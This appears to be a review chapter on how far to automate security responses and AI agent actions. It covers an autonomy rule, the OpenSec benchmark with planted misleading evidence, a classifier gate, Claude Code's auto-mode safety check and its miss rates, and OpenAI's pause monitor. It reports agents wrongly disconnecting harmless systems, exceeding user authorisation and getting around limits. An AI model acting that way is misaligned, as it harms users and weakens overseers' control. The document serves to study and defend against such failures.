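CISA's advice depends mostly on the kind of AI and the setting. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, starts from the action instead and proposes a rule for how far an organisation should automate each one. The rule uses five properties:

- consequence, or how much harm the action does if it is wrong
- reversibility, or whether and how quickly someone can undo it
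- time-criticality, or how short the time for deciding is compared with the time a competent person needs
- verifiability, or whether something independent of the AI can check its judgement
- adversarial exposure, or whether an attacker can influence the evidence.

The rule sets a maximum level of autonomy for each action. At the highest level, the machine acts and people learn of it afterwards, if at all. This level suits actions that are harmless, easy to undo, easy to check and hard for an attacker to influence, such as removing duplicate alerts. At the second level, the machine acts within limits that an accountable person set beforehand, and people can halt it and audit a sample of its actions. At the third, a person approves each action. At the fourth, the machine only advises, and at the lowest, a person does the work.

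Blocking an internet address is one of Ghanem's examples. If the block expires automatically, the machine may act within preset limits, because a mistaken block soon ends and an attack could be over before anyone reviews it. The action doesn't qualify for the highest level, since an attacker can influence which addresses look suspicious.

Ghanem doesn't discuss disabling a service account, which is a login that software uses for tasks such as running a company's backups. The closest example is disconnecting a working server, which the machine may do itself only if the organisation has tested an automatic way to restore it. The same condition makes sense for service accounts, because switching one back on is quick but doesn't rerun the backups that failed while it was off. An organisation should therefore require approval unless it can restart the failed jobs automatically.

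Plant shutdown is harder to assign a level, and Ghanem accepts that physical systems need separate treatment because many of their actions can't be undone. If we apply the rule anyway, the machine may act within preset limits when an independent pressure transmitter confirms the hazard and there is no time for review. But Ghanem elsewhere defines those limits as covering only reversible actions, and shutting down a plant that takes a week to restart hardly qualifies. If the only evidence is a language model's reading of network logs, which an intruder may have altered, the machine may only advise. The level for the same shutdown can therefore depend on what triggers it, which seems right.

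The rule's main weakness is that "consequence" covers only the harm from acting wrongly. Suppose wrongly disabling an account costs £5,000, and failing to disable a stolen one costs £5 million. Under the threshold formula, the system should disable the account if the chance that it is stolen exceeds about 0.1 per cent. Ghanem's rule could still forbid this if the action is hard to undo and nobody can check the evidence in time. In the rule's defence, few detectors can reliably tell a probability of 0.1 per cent from one of 0.01 per cent, and a rule that ignores the estimate is safer when the estimate is poor. But an organisation should at least work out what it loses by waiting.

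Verifiability also needs care when one AI checks another. Suppose two models each misjudge 10 per cent of alerts. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong about 1 per cent of the time. But if one alert in ten is hard, and each model gets 55 per cent of the hard alerts and 5 per cent of the easy ones wrong, both are wrong about 3.25 per cent of the time. The general formula is

P(both wrong) = P(first wrong) · P(second wrong) + covariance

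where the covariance measures how far the two find the same cases difficult. Ghanem expects it to be larger when both models learned from similar data, and therefore wants organisations to measure it instead of assuming that two suppliers' products fail independently. Studies of AI-written programs have found shared failures of this kind. Nobody has yet measured them across the whole cycle of building, defending and testing software.

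In this scheme, people mostly set limits, answer for the results and keep the power to stop the system. Ghanem describes this as moving the human decision "upstream". Relocating the decision is therefore a goal for an organisation here, whether or not the relocation argument is true of every automated system.

### AI agents that respond to intrusions

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, choosing each one in light of the results so far. An agent that investigates an intrusion and disconnects computers by itself is a learned system choosing the response. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four language models in this role. In each simulated incident, an attacker steals a password and works towards the company's data over up to 15 steps. The agent can read logs, emails and alerts, and it can isolate a computer, block a web domain or reset a user's account without asking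 anyone. Some of the evidence contains text the attacker planted to mislead the agent. Each model handled 40 incidents.

| Model | Incidents in which it contained something | Incidents with at least one wrong containment | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 |

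Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they often acted against harmless targets too. Barnes concludes that they could detect the threat but lacked restraint. They looked at trustworthy evidence about the target before only 37.5 to 54.2 per cent of their containment actions, so in Ghanem's terms they often acted without a check.

Barnes considers Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly calibrated because it waited longer and made wrong containments in fewer incidents. But it did not act in more than a third of all incidents. In the 25 where it acted, it made at least one wrong containment in 18, or 72 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for DeepSeek 3.2. So Claude's better record came mostly from acting less often, and there is little sign that its judgement was better when it acted.

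The benchmark's scoring also shows how an objective can contain a threshold. An agent gains 1 point for a correct containment, loses 0.5 for a wrong one and loses nothing for a missed one. Ignoring some smaller terms, containing a target raises the expected score whenever

q > 0.5 · (1 − q)

where q is the probability that the target is part of the attack. The threshold is therefore one in three. A hospital wouldn't want an agent to disconnect a ward's computers on a one-in-three suspicion, and an agent trained on these points could learn to do exactly that. Barnes warns that a high score doesn't show that an agent is fit for use. DeepSeek 3.2 had the highest score of the four, with wrong containments in 65 per cent of its incidents.

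These were simulations, and all four models date from around late 2025. Much stronger models have come out since, so error rates may now be lower. *SecRespond* (2026) tested 23 models on responding after an intruder has broken in. The models reliably found the problems that an alert pointed to, but they struggled to investigate beyond the alert and to clean up completely. An agent with both weaknesses could disconnect a harmless server and leave the intruder's other way in open.

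A designer can limit the damage by restricting what the model can do. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) lets a language model investigate but puts a fixed program between it and the network. The model has to submit a report in a set format, and the program carries out the requested action only if it is on an approved list. In the experiments, the only approved action was blocking network traffic to a particular destination, so the model chose only whether to block and what to block.

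The system contained the simulated attack in 13 of 18 trials. In four others, the attack went ahead because the program rejected a badly formatted report, and in the remaining trial the model decided not to act. The design does record why each failure happened, so an engineer can fix it. During the trials, the program didn't check whether the destination appeared in the network data the model had seen. Barbieri and colleagues checked this afterwards and suggest adding the check to the program.

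Every trial contained an attack, so these results don't measure how often the agent would block legitimate traffic. The first block came 26 to 76 seconds after the system started responding. That is faster than a human analyst but far slower than the "milliseconds" that cyber defenders once hoped for, and the pressure vessel's tank could have burst in that time. For the fastest hazards, a fixed response is still better, if only because a language model takes too long to choose one.

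### Replacing a coding agent's approval prompts

Coding agents run commands on a programmer's computer and sometimes on shared systems, where a wrong command can delete data that many people need. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users approved 93 per cent of these requests. It later reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the figure was 97 per cent by August 2026.

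Most of the commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out whether people were checking, the company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, at one point in each session, replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. They refused about 17 per cent of the time early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so programmers in real jobs may do better. But Bainbridge would have predicted the decline during a session.

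Auto mode replaces most of these requests with an automatic check:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead, as do actions that match narrow permissions the user has given.
2. Ordinary changes to the project's own files go ahead.
3. A language model judges everything else, using written rules about what to block.
4. If it blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way to do the task or asks the user for permission.
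5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over the approvals.

The model in step 3 is a learned detector whose response someone fixed in advance. It supervises the coding agent, a learned system that chooses what to do. Unusually, people wrote the detector's rules in ordinary language. Anyone can read the rule that the agent mustn't cause irreversible loss, but only the model determines whether a particular command breaks it.

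In the test with 1,053 people, this check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that it had let through. Requiring approval from both the check and a person would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, while constantly interrupting people.

The check performs worse when the danger is harder to judge. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses the company examined, the model correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some code hasn't necessarily authorised it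 to overwrite the project's history. In these cases, the detector selected the wrong response because it misjudged authorisation, so identifying danger more accurately wouldn't have helped.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a separate test in which the check missed 81 per cent of the risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous situations. Neither this result nor Anthropic's is an estimate of everyday performance, because this test was designed to be difficult and Anthropic's used obviously dangerous commands. The two figures mainly show how much the check's success depends on whether the user's permission is clear.

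The check also involves a threshold choice. A quick first stage flags actions, and a slower second stage reconsiders them. Adding the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent, but raised the share of dangerous ones missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage is worthwhile only if a missed dangerous action does less than about 780 times the harm of a needless block. A needless block usually leads to one more attempt, while deleting a customer database would do far more harm than 780 extra attempts. Adding the second stage is easier to defend if dangerous actions are much rarer than one in 1,000, or if frequent blocks would lead users to turn off the check.

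In June 2026, almost half of active command-line users already had their own rules allowing certain commands in advance, and Anthropic considers most of those rules broad enough to allow practically anything. These users had made one sweeping decision so that they wouldn't have to approve hundreds of commands individually. Anthropic is therefore partly comparing its check with no review at all, and the check clearly seems better than that. It still advises people to personally review an agent's actions when the agent makes high-stakes changes to working systems.

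### Pausing an agent that works for days

A check on each action can miss harm that builds up over many actions, none of which looks serious by itself. This matters more for agents that work for days without supervision. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company dealt with this problem. After one of its models behaved in unwanted ways during internal use, staff withdrew access to the model, built new tests and safeguards, and then restored limited access.

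One safeguard is a monitor that follows all of the agent's work and looks for signs that the agent is getting around a limit set by the user or by OpenAI. The monitor can automatically pause the session and alert the user, who can examine what the agent has done. The user then decides whether to let the work continue, as they might after a false alarm. OpenAI tested the safeguards on a small set of earlier tasks in which the model had misbehaved. They caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed actions to be of low severity, but it published no error rates.

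Pausing usually works well for software because most tasks can wait. It works less well if the agent is halfway through moving a database, because stopping then may leave records in two places. In such cases, someone has to identify a point where the work can safely stop, just as a reactor's designers have to find a safe path to shutdown.

Groups of agents may need a faster stop, since a mistake by one can spread to the others. In *Airlock* (2026), experimenters fed a false calendar entry to a group of AI agents that controlled meeting rooms. After an alarm signalled the problem, agents running on the Qwen model carried out 60 wrong actions, such as switching lamps and making announcements, but none when the system contained them automatically. Containment took a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to approve. The count excludes any harm the agents did before the alarm.

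When OpenAI's monitor pauses the agent, the user has to decide whether the work continues, whereas Claude Code can often find another way after a block without asking anyone. If most pauses are false alarms, users may learn to press "continue" without looking, as they did with permission requests. The user also wants the task finished, so they are poorly placed to judge whether the agent should stop.

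However, there is some reason to expect users to decide more carefully when a monitor pauses rarely and shows them the whole course of the work. Anthropic found that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code showed them, but 3 per cent of its requests to run individual commands. Some users probably rejected plans just because they wanted the work done differently. But users also see far fewer plans than commands, and each plan shows them where the work is heading.
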